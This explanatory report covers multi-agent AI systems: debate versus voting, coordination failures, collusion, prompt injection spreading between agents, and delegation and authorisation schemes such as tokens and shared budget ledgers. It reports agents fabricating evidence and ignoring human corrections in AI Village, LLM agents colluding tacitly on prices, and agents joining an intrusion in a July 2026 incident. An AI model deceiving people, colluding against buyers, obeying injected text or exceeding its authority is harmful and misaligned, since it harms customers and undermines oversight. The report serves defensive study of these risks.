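A team of five agents that debates for three rounds calls its model about 15 times. To find out whether the debate helps, researchers need to compare the team with one model given a similar number of attempts. A simple method is to ask that model the same question many times, without showing it the earlier answers, and take the most common answer.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalysed nine studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues. Among the comparisons that could be checked against both a single attempt and a vote over several answers from one model, teams beat the single attempt in 123. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared against the vote. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than votes or opponents with the same budget. But six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average doesn't show how often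 teams help in general.

He also ran an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, but the debate used 40% more tokens.

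*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require combining several facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams across three model families. The explanation, from information theory, is that a message summarising a document cannot contain more information about the answer than the document does, and may contain less. If every agent has the same document, discussion adds no information. Discussion can still help a model use the information it has better, but so can letting a single agent think for longer.

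*EvoMAS* (2026) provides a counterexample, reported by the developers of a system that automatically searches for good team designs. On software repair with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their team of agents fixed 42.7% of the faults using 29 million tokens. A single agent that kept trying until it had used as many tokens fixed 33.6%, no more than it had with 2.3 million. Choosing the best of ten attempts used 40 million tokens and fixed 37.8%. The developers report a similar advantage for their team with the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Kim and colleagues found small losses for teams on tasks from the same collection, perhaps because they used fixed designs that were not adapted to the tasks.

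### A test with simulated customers

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In the multi-agent team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor interpreted the company's rules. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The single agent had no token limit, and the team's limit was high enough to fit even the single agent's longest conversation.

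The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic technical checks, and in the remaining one it was unclear which did better. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two combinations where the single agent was clearly below 45%, and the rule therefore predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The advisor's main purpose was to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but it did not measurably do so.

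Some of these losses probably stem from a design flaw. The orchestrator was not given the descriptions of the database tools, so it issued orders without information about which commands existed. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders to change records exactly as written. In a small follow-up test, Yang and Shi gave the orchestrator the descriptions, and the agent carried out 13 of 18 such orders exactly, but they did not repeat the full comparison. The simulated customer also affected the results. With a different simulator, the team led by 10 points in the combination that had been too close to call.

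This is a warning against dividing the work so that the planning agent lacks information the acting agent has. Systems that route each query to one specialist mostly avoid the problem.

### When does a second opinion help?

Suppose three agents each answer correctly 80% of the time, and the final answer is the one that at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore correct in 89.6% of cases, so voting reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4%.

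If the agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the shop pays for three agents and gets the accuracy of one. Real agents probably fall between this case and full independence. If they always succeed or fail together on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, the majority is right in 84.8% of cases. Voting can reduce accuracy when agents are usually wrong. If three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right in only 35.2% of cases.

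Discussion can lead agents to make the same errors. In the experiment with Llama, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when the five answers were produced separately. A manager who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would be misled more often after a debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to show when this kind of influence reduces accuracy. The model assumes that each round of discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability *a* and misleads a right one with probability *b*, whatever the other agents think. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, one round changes that share by *a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*. Discussion therefore improves accuracy when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and reduces it when *p* is above. With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, this threshold is 67%. If 50% of the agents start out right, the share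 rises to 55% after one round, but if 80% start out right, it falls to 76%.

Using different models might make errors more independent, but the benefits so far are small. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a small Qwen model, their errors became less correlated, yet the vote improved by only 0.3 points. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in debating teams and gained 2 points on average, which they attribute largely to the stronger model. The correlation figures come from small open models, so a company can't use them to estimate how often today's leading commercial models would make the same mistake. Shared errors also matter between companies, since a supplier's agent may run on the same model as the shop's and make the same mistakes.

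A check that does not depend on another model's opinion avoids this problem. A program can test code, and the shop's software can compare an order with the previous month's sales. Reid and colleagues point out that checking an agent's work in law takes a qualified practitioner. A second agent may therefore be the only cheap check there.

### Sharing information that no single agent has

Most of these experiments give every agent the same information or let an orchestrator distribute it, but companies communicate because each knows something the other doesn't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a simplified version of this situation, in which five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six further criteria favoured the right one, and each agent saw only two of these, but together the agents had enough information to choose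 correctly.

An agent that saw all the criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time after a debate, which is worse than guessing. Voting without discussion used a similar number of tokens and scored only 1.0%, because nearly every voter started from the same misleading evidence. In the debates, the agents mostly failed to share what they knew. All five mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. The content of their messages may not explain why debate beat voting, since the agents scored 24.8% when the experimenter replaced their messages with ones about other questions.

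The main test used the small Llama model, and stronger models may share information better. A somewhat larger model did no better in a trial with 50 questions, answering all of them correctly with the full evidence but none when the evidence was split among agents. These agents had every reason to cooperate, whereas a supplier's agent may have instructions not to reveal its costs or its other customers' orders.

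Nearly all the comparisons in this field connect agents with the same owner and goal, so they provide little evidence about gains between organisations. A shop's agent cannot overrule a supplier's agent the way an orchestrator can overrule its own workers. The market simulation published by *Harvard Business Review* did represent different companies, but it only compared sets of rules with each other, not with the emails and phone calls that companies use now.

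A fair test would be to place similar orders through agents and through staff, then compare the errors, delays and costs for both the shop and its suppliers. Counting only the shop's results could be misleading, because if its agent asks 30 suppliers for quotations, the shop may get a better price while 29 suppliers pay for the computing to answer without making a sale.

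## What goes wrong when agents are connected?

Besides using up computing power, connected agents can cause failures that none of them would cause alone. They may misread one another, pass on false information, keep prices high or use up a resource they all need.

### Why separate tests are not enough

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, demonstrate the problem with two simulated drivers. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A third model described each traffic scene to both. The trained models failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

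Each driver followed a rule that works when everyone shares it, so a test among drivers from its own country would probably not have revealed the problem. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now old, but the failures did not come from a lack of driving skill, and the special training made the pair perform worse.

A test of one agent shows how it responds to inputs the tester chose. Once the agent is connected, its inputs come from other agents, whose messages partly depend on what it sent them. The number of situations to test also grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can be in any of ten states, two agents have 100 possible combinations and six have a million. Agents adapt to one another too, so a failure may appear only after many exchanges.

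Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system in a closed environment. Testers start with a few agents and a small set of permitted actions, then add more as they gain confidence. They also introduce faults on purpose, such as late replies or corrupted messages, to see whether the system contains the damage or makes it worse.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate:

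- Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways, like the two drivers who both want to let the ambulance through.
- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. It includes open disputes, but also fishing fleets that empty a lake.
- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as when rival sellers keep prices high.

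Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at predicting what others will do. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that harms others.

Some failures depend more on an agent's weaknesses than on its goals. An agent that believes a false message can mislead other agents, whether they are allies or rivals. Hammond and colleagues treat such weaknesses as risk factors that can contribute to any of the three failures. Reid and colleagues instead sort failures by mechanism, which makes it easier to match each failure with a remedy.

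### One field, two meanings

Suppose the shop's order has a field labelled "deadline" that contains Friday's date. The shop's agent uses this field for the day the coffee must arrive, and the supplier's agent uses it for the day the coffee leaves the warehouse. Both agents report success, but the shop runs out of coffee at the weekend. Neither company's log contains an error, because each agent acted correctly under its own definition of the field.

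Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents, for example when one withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. Because the figure covers only failures, it doesn't show how often agents misunderstand each other. They cite no comparable figure for exchanges between companies, where the evidence is mainly reasoning from cases like the shop's and experiments like the one with the drivers.

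Structured forms prevent some misunderstandings between agents. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text that omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had sent a form, the empty fields would have led the booking agent to ask for the missing details.

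To solve the shop's problem, the companies have to agree on what "deadline" means, for instance by writing in their contract that it is the time by which goods reach the buyer's address. A form does not help, because the "deadline" field is filled in but the companies understand it differently. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents state the terms of a deal before either commits to it. This works only if the agents say exactly what will happen. If both reply "deadline: Friday", their statements match and the misunderstanding remains, whereas "the coffee leaves our warehouse on Friday" would expose it.

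### False and malicious text

Agents tend to accept what other agents send them. AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues describe how, in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name implied that it held the 93 contacts, rather than pointing out that there was no list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

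Using models from different companies did not prevent this, perhaps because the problem came from a file the agents all relied on rather than from shared training. A label showing who created the file and from what source would have helped more.

People can also plant misleading text on purpose. A prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. If the instruction also makes the agent pass the text on, the text can spread from agent to agent like a computer virus. The shop's agent could then receive it from a supplier that the shop has trusted for years, because the supplier's agent had read a web page containing it.

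The best-known count of injection attempts comes from Moltbook, the social network for agents. A risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam, cited by Reid and colleagues, recorded 506 attempts there in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from a single source. A separate disclosure showed that outsiders could alter existing posts, so a post could become harmful after someone had checked it.

The count shows that agents reading public websites already encounter these attacks. It does not show how many agents read or obeyed the posts, or whether any passed them on, so the 506 attempts could have compromised thousands of agents or none. A company also cannot use the count to estimate its own risk, because few companies' agents spend their time on a social network.

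Controlled tests give some idea of what happens once bad text enters a group of agents. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive adversary joined a debate among agents and reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In another experiment, Barrak found that in a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure.

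A company can protect itself by having a separate agent with no power to act read and rewrite outside text. Malicious text might still mislead this agent, but the agent could not place an order, for example. Rewriting can also break up hidden instructions, but it does not correct false claims. The company can limit the damage further by giving its other agents few permissions.

Companies have to cooperate to find the source of an attack. Each piece of text would need a label recording its origin, and every company that passed the text on would have to keep that label. If one company removed it, the companies after it could no longer use it to trace the text.

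### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two suppliers buy coffee at $6 a bag, and each sells 50 bags a week at $10, for a profit of $200. One cuts its price to $9, sells all 100 bags that week and makes $300. The next week the other matches the new price, and each now makes $150. The price cut gains the first supplier $100 once, then costs it $50 every week. A pricing agent that learns this from its sales records will stop cutting prices, and the shops that buy the coffee will keep paying $10.

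The two suppliers' agents have kept prices high without messaging each other and without either owner asking for high prices. Economists call this tacit collusion, and software that checked the agents' messages would not detect it.

Tacit collusion has probably already affected prices in at least one real market. Assad and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In local markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by about 36%. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

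Experiments make it easier to isolate the cause. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which simple programs repeatedly set prices and learned from the results. The programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, though the stability of those prices depended on timing and on what each program could observe. Asaria and colleagues cite a later experiment in which language models also reached prices above the competitive level when they could communicate only through their prices.

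### Testing a ban against enforcement

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules can stop language models from colluding. Two companies, each run by a language model, sold the same two products in a simulated market over many rounds. The companies chose how much to produce, and the total determined the price, which economists call Cournot competition. The models could see past quantities, prices and profits, but could not message each other.

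They took this design from Lin and colleagues (2024), who had given each company lower costs for one of the products. In all ten runs that Lin and colleagues reported for this case, the companies divided the market, each concentrating on the product it could make more cheaply and almost abandoning the other.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rules about collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a public "governance graph" specified how a company could move from good standing to a warning, a fine and a suspension, and how it could return to good standing. An ordinary program checked quantities and market shares and applied the penalties. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

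| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings.

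Penalties can deter collusion where a ban alone does not. Let Δπ be the extra profit from colluding in each round, *p* the probability that the program detects it, and *S* the expected loss from the resulting penalties. Collusion stops being worthwhile when *pS* ≥ Δπ. If colluding brings in an extra $100 per round and the program detects it 25% of the time, the expected loss from penalties must be at least $400. A ban without penalties sets *S* to zero, so an agent that only maximises profit has no reason to obey it.

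The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs with enforced rules, so it mostly corrected collusion after signs of it had appeared. The results may also overstate the benefit, because the collusion score measured the same two things the program penalised, specialisation and market concentration. Agents might have found other ways to limit competition that neither the program nor the score would detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

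Dividing a market also doesn't always raise prices. In Lin and colleagues' market, the price of each product was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total quantity. One company often settled near 80 units and the other near 5, which gives a price of 57.5. If each had chosen its most profitable quantity given the other's, they would have produced about 47 and 27 units, and the price would have been about 63. Buyers therefore paid less in the divided market, though they depended almost entirely on one seller. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement changes how agents share a market, but weaker evidence that it would lower prices.

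Someone other than the sellers has to police collusion, because the sellers gain from the high prices. A marketplace operator could watch for sellers whose prices rise together and suspend their agents. But a poor harvest also raises every seller's prices at once, so the operator would need information about costs before it could treat matching prices as collusion.

### Using up a resource and reacting at once

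Suppose the coffee supplier's stock system can answer 1,000 queries an hour, and 50 shops' agents each send 20. When coffee becomes scarce, one agent starts sending 40 queries an hour to find new stock before the others do. The rest follow, and the system receives 2,000 queries an hour. It can answer only half, so each agent gets no more answers than before. An agent that kept sending 20 might get only 10 answers.

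Piatti and colleagues tested this kind of problem in GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or an environment they can pollute. According to Reid and colleagues, agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have preserved it by taking less. An agent may not conserve a resource unless someone tells it to, even if its owner assumes it will.

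A shop that restrains only its own agent loses out to the others, so the remedy has to apply to every shop. The supplier could set a quota for each shop or charge for queries above a limit. Researchers studying fisheries and other shared resources have found that communities can preserve them through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each offence. The governance graph uses similar steps.

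Agents can also disrupt a market by reacting to the same signal at the same time. If an energy company cuts its price slightly, thousands of shopping agents might switch their customers to it on the same day. The company then raises its price because it cannot cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, where the same thing happens. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading programs, which were not language models either, contributed to a fall that temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares.

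Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, and automatic pauses like those on stock exchanges. Delays give people time to respond, but they also hold up urgent orders, such as coffee that a shop needs the same day.

Designers disagree about how much of the rules to reveal. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact conditions that trigger a pause, because agents could otherwise stay just below the limit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish all the rules, so that agents can respond to the penalties and outsiders can check that the operator applied them correctly. A marketplace could publish the penalties and keep the detection thresholds private, but sellers would then find it harder to contest a fine.

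### Simulations, controlled tests and real events

A simulation shows what agents do in an invented setting. A controlled test also changes one condition at a time, so researchers can tell which change affected the result. Real events show that a failure can happen outside an experiment, but often leave its cause or frequency unclear.

The most serious real incident so far took place in July 2026. Törnberg reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an intrusion into another company's systems.

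| Evidence | Kind | Language models? | Agents from different organisations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resources in GovSim | Simulation | Yes | No |
| Divided market (Lin and colleagues) | Simulation | Yes | Only in the simulation |
| Drivers and ambulances | Controlled test | Yes | Only in the simulation |
| Ban and enforced rules | Controlled test | Yes | Only in the simulation |
| Persuasive adversary in a debate | Controlled test | Yes | No |
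| Missing contact list in AI Village | Real event | Yes | No, one operator |
| Injection attempts on Moltbook | Real event | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Real event | Yes | No, one company |
| German petrol prices | Real event | No | Yes |
| 2010 Flash Crash | Real event | No | Yes |

Only the Moltbook count involves language models run by different owners in a real setting, and it covers attempted attacks rather than harm. Reid and colleagues add that public vulnerability records contain confirmed incidents of malicious text in add-ons for agents, so some attacks have gone further than an attempt. The evidence here includes no real case of misread fields, collusion or exhausted resources involving language models from different companies.

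Companies rarely connect their agents to other companies' agents, so there have been few opportunities for these failures. The short record is therefore weak evidence of how often they would occur if such connections became common. The petrol stations and the Flash Crash show that simpler programs can cause two of these failures.

### Are these old problems?

Australia's industry department acknowledges in its summary of the report by Reid and colleagues that none of the failures it covers is entirely new. Companies have long misread one another's contracts, viruses spread between computers before language models existed, and rival sellers can keep prices high without meeting. A sceptic could conclude that lawyers, security teams and competition authorities already know how to handle them.

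But Reid and colleagues call some of the failures new because agents break the assumptions behind the usual safeguards. Agents act faster and in greater numbers than people, and leave people fewer chances to catch a mistake. An error could pass through several companies before anyone reads the first message. Stock exchanges already face this problem and can pause trading automatically. Most markets for coffee or insurance have not needed such a mechanism, because the people in them acted slowly enough for others to step in.

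A thousand copies of an agent can make the same mistake at once, whereas employees make different mistakes, so one may notice what another has missed. Ordinary software has this weakness too, and a faulty update can stop many computers on the same day. A flaw in a language model is harder to find beforehand because it may appear only with certain wording. However, an owner can correct every copy at once, which is faster than retraining a thousand employees.

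The reply is strongest on identity. An employee who cheats a customer risks dismissal and a bad reference, but an owner can replace a discredited agent with a copy, which, as Törnberg argues, weakens both reputation and punishment. One owner can also run many agents that pose as independent customers and praise one another, much as sellers buy fake reviews. The owner can still be punished, provided the other side can identify them.

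The sceptic is largely right about the causes, and old remedies such as quotas and trading pauses remain useful. But remedies work less well when they depend on a person having time to intervene or something to lose. Many employees would obey a written ban on price-fixing for fear of losing their jobs, but in the simulated market such a ban barely changed what the agents did.

### Why companies rarely test their agents together

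The shop cannot copy its supplier's agent into a test environment because the supplier keeps the agent's model, instructions and tools private. The supplier may also change them without notice. On a marketplace, the shop may not know in advance which agents it will deal with.

If no joint test with the supplier is available, the shop can build a substitute for the supplier's agent, for example by using a second copy of its own. Reid and colleagues recommend this, but consider the results less reliable. The substitute may share the assumptions that the test needs to expose. Two copies of the shop's agent would both take "deadline" to mean the day of arrival, so the test would succeed even if the supplier's agent understood the word differently.

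Rare failures also take many test orders to find. If agents misunderstand each other once in 1,000 orders, a test with 100 independent orders has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. The companies would need about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing it. They would have to repeat much of this testing whenever either company changed its model.

Companies also have reasons to keep the results private, because a joint test could reveal a supplier's lowest price or a weakness that an attacker could use. Reid and colleagues expect concern for reputation to limit how many failures are reported, and public databases mostly record harm that is already known. A company deciding whether to pay for a joint test therefore has little evidence of what the test might prevent.

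A shop and its one regular supplier could start by running last year's orders through their agents with deliveries and payments switched off, then comparing what each side recorded as agreed. This would reveal differences in dates and quantities without either company disclosing its agent's instructions.

Collusion and failures involving shared resources are harder to test for, because they appear only with several competitors and over many rounds. Reid and colleagues propose a permanent test environment where organisations could enter their own agents and share the results. A marketplace would admit only agents that had taken part. Researchers are developing environments in which agents compete and cooperate, but these would need changes before separate companies could enter their agents without handing them over.

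## On whose authority does an agent act when another agent asks?

A joint test can show that two companies' agents understand an order the same way, but not that anyone authorised the order. The supplier also needs to know whose order it is and whether that person permitted it, but a valid login often leaves both unclear.

### Three questions behind one login

Suppose a researcher lets a laboratory agent spend up to $500 with approved suppliers until Friday. When the agent places an order, the supplier has to establish which agent is asking, whom it represents, and what it may do now. Any of these can change without the others. The same agent may also order for a second researcher, who has a different budget. The first researcher may replace the agent with another. On Saturday, the same agent may still represent the same researcher, but its permission to spend has expired.

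The easiest way to set up the agent is to give it the researcher's username and password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this as impersonating the user. The supplier's records don't show whether a person or an agent placed the order. The agent can also do anything the account allows. It only needs to buy $500 of supplies, but it could order a $20,000 microscope or change the delivery address. The researcher can write the $500 limit into the agent's instructions, but the supplier has no record of it, and the agent may misread it or follow an injected instruction instead.

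When an agent uses a person's login, the service can also misjudge what the agent can do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal as a physician. The portal gives it all the patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment that it cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks a standard warning that the agent did not use all the information. If the login had described the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

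With OAuth, people don't have to share their password, but according to *AI Identity* (2026), it assumes that a person is there to consent and that one client contacts one service. But an agent may work overnight and pass parts of its job to several other agents. Developers who apply OAuth to agents unchanged reuse the person's token or issue broad, permanent keys, which brings back the problems of the shared password.

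### The confused deputy

An agent with its own login can still use its permissions for someone who doesn't have them. Suppose the university has a purchasing agent that may order anything, and a student has an agent that may only look up prices. The student's agent asks the purchasing agent to order a laptop. If the purchasing agent checks only whether it may buy laptops itself, it places the order, and the student gets a laptop they weren't allowed to buy.

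Computer scientists call such a program a "confused deputy". Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a system folder containing billing records. When a user named the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrote the records, although the user had no right to change them. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and nothing in the system showed which it was using.

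Agents are easier to confuse than compilers because any text they read can contain a hidden request. If text on a web page gets the purchasing agent to ship a laptop, it exploits the same weakness that the student's agent does. The remedy is to attach to each request the permission it depends on, so that the software carrying out the order checks what the student may buy. When a request passes through several agents, the link to the original permission is easy to lose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarise something and also inherits the right to edit.

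### Each grant inside the one before

Most proposals treat delegation as a chain, in which a researcher authorises a laboratory agent, the laboratory agent authorises a helper, and the helper may authorise another agent. Attenuation means that each agent may pass on all or part of the authority it was given, but no more. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the scopes of these three grants, in order, then S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

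The rule applies to every part of the scope separately. The laboratory agent may let a helper spend $200 with one approved supplier until Thursday. It may not extend the deadline to Saturday, even if it lowers the amount to $50. Some scopes have no obvious order. Permission to read every file is neither wider nor narrower than permission to edit one, so a university would have to grant them separately.

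*AgentCap* (2026) shows how software could check such a chain. Each agent that delegates signs a token, a short digital record of the helper's limits. When the helper makes a request, the software checks every token from the helper's back to the first. It verifies the signature, confirms that the limits lie within those of the previous token in the chain, and checks that nobody has revoked the grant. Every token must pass these checks for each new request, even if the same chain passed earlier. Separate rules limit which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long the chain may become.

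*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, likewise requires services to check the whole delegation chain and forbids any step that grants more authority than the delegator has. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this agreement an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus. In April 2026, *AI Identity* reported that no widely deployed token carried a verifiable delegation chain.

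### Carrying the permission in a token

South and colleagues propose to answer the supplier's three questions with three tokens:

- An agent-ID token identifies the laboratory agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- A user ID token, which is the same as in ordinary logins today, identifies the researcher.
- A delegation token, which the researcher signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

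In his paper for the OpenID Foundation, South describes a simpler design, in which one OAuth token names both the user and the agent. With either design, the supplier can record who authorised the order and which agent placed it.

When the laboratory agent brings in a helper, the helper needs a token with narrower limits. The agent can request one from a central authorisation server through OAuth Token Exchange. The server applies the university's current policy and can refuse new tokens once the researcher withdraws permission, but every delegation has to wait for the server's response. Token formats such as Biscuits and Macaroons let the agent create the narrower token itself without contacting the server. This suits agents from organisations that don't share a server, but it makes a grant harder to withdraw.

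*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) uses Biscuit tokens to carry delegation chains over both MCP and A2A. A2A can require a login, but Prakash points out that neither protocol verifies an agent's identity. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In a test with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the total time, and Prakash reports that it rejected all 600 attempted attacks. These are the designer's own tests, but they suggest that computing overhead does not prevent wider use of such tokens.

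Agents from different organisations may also describe the same permission differently. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent first reply with its interpretation of the request. For example, an accounting agent asked for financial data by a project-management agent might reply that it understands this as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves that interpretation, and ordinary access-control software enforces it. South and colleagues do not consider language models reliable enough to enforce limits written in prose. They did not test their design with working agents.

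### Recalculating the permission at each request

A token's contents stay fixed even if circumstances change. The framework in *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026) instead keeps a live record of who has delegated to whom, and software checks this record before each action. The framework distinguishes six kinds of delegation.

| Kind | Example in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do everything the researcher may do |
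| Scoped | The agent may order supplies but not open personnel files |
| Conditional | The agent may order only from inside the university's network |
| Depth-bounded | The agent may pass the task to a helper, but the helper may not pass it on |
| Temporal | The permission ends on Friday |
| Group | Two of three laboratory heads must approve |

Kinds can be combined, and the researcher's $500 permission is both scoped and temporal. Full delegation amounts to the impersonation described above.

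Ibrahim and Li use the term "envelope" for the resources an agent may use at a given moment and the conditions on their use. A resource falls within the envelope if a delegation to the agent covers it and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to. The delegation must come, directly or through other agents, from someone who may use the resource. Suppose the researcher's delegation to the laboratory agent covers a folder of chemistry protocols that the researcher may open, and the agent has a session in the chemistry department. The agent can open the folder until its session ends or the delegation expires.

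The university already has rules about which people may open the folder. The framework leaves these rules in place and adds an "overlay" for agents. To open the folder, an agent needs both a valid chain of authorisation from a person who may open it and an active session in the right department. Ibrahim and Li prove that the overlay never changes what people may do, and that an agent gets access only if a chain leads back to a person with the same permission.

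A team of coding agents illustrates the benefit of limiting each agent's permissions. One agent reads a design document that contains a hidden instruction to deploy code. The instruction may mislead the agent, but the software blocks the deployment because the agent has permission only to read. A confused deputy is still possible. If the reading agent repeats the instruction in its summary and a planning agent passes it to a coding agent that may deploy code, every permission check succeeds.

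The proof also guarantees less than attenuation would, because it requires the person to have the permission but doesn't require each delegation in the chain to have passed it on. If the researcher may both read and edit a folder, the basic formula also lets a helper edit it, even if the researcher wanted the helper only to read it. To prevent this, the university would have to rule out editing in a condition attached to the delegation. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of attenuation to later work.

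To measure how much the overlay slowed checks, they generated 13 artificial datasets modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest had 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. They ran 1,000 operations on each dataset with and without the overlay. In the runs with the overlay, a fifth of the operations added new delegations and sessions. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even on the largest dataset, but the average time there more than doubled because some checks became much slower. Organisations could probably tolerate the delay. The benchmark didn't test whether the checks would stop an attack, because it included no language models.

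The framework assumes a central system that all the agents can reach and trust, so it works better within one university than between a university and its suppliers. Tokens can pass between organisations, and Ibrahim and Li allow incoming tokens to add relationships to the live record.

### Why two grants of $500 can cost $1,000

Attenuation limits what each helper can spend, but not their combined spending. Suppose the laboratory agent starts one helper to buy chemicals and another to buy glassware, and gives each $500 to spend with approved suppliers until Friday. Both grants pass the check because each lies within the researcher's original scope. Neither helper can spend $600, but together they can spend $1,000.

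Any number of agents can follow the same list of approved suppliers without this problem, but each purchase leaves less money for the other agents. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, note that Prakash's tokens can carry a dollar limit, but that it is a ceiling for each token rather than a running balance. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each one checks only its own spending. The laboratory therefore needs a second rule capping the helpers' combined spending at $500.

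One way to enforce this is to split the money in advance, with $250 for each helper. Then neither helper has to consult anyone before buying. But if the chemicals cost $300 and the glassware $100, the first helper cannot complete its order, even though the second has $150 left over.

*Token Budgets* (2026) describes a test with the same drawback. Three workers each had to reserve 31 units of money for a call to a language model. When the software split 60 units equally, each worker got 20 and none could make its call, although 60 units would have covered one. With 100 units, each got 33, and all three finished, spending 69 in total. The paper also catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget, but this count doesn't show how often delegation was the cause.

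With a shared running balance, both helpers draw on the same $500. Before placing an order, a helper reserves the order's maximum possible cost in a common ledger, which rejects any reservation larger than the available balance.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher grants $500 | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| The chemicals helper reserves $300 | $200 | $300 | $0 |
| The glassware helper asks for $250 and the ledger refuses | $200 | $300 | $0 |
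| The chemicals supplier charges $280 | $220 | $0 | $280 |
| The glassware helper reserves $200 and sends its order | $20 | $200 | $280 |

The three amounts always add up to $500. The ledger must check the balance and reserve the money in one step. Otherwise both helpers could read a balance of $500 at the same moment and both spend it.

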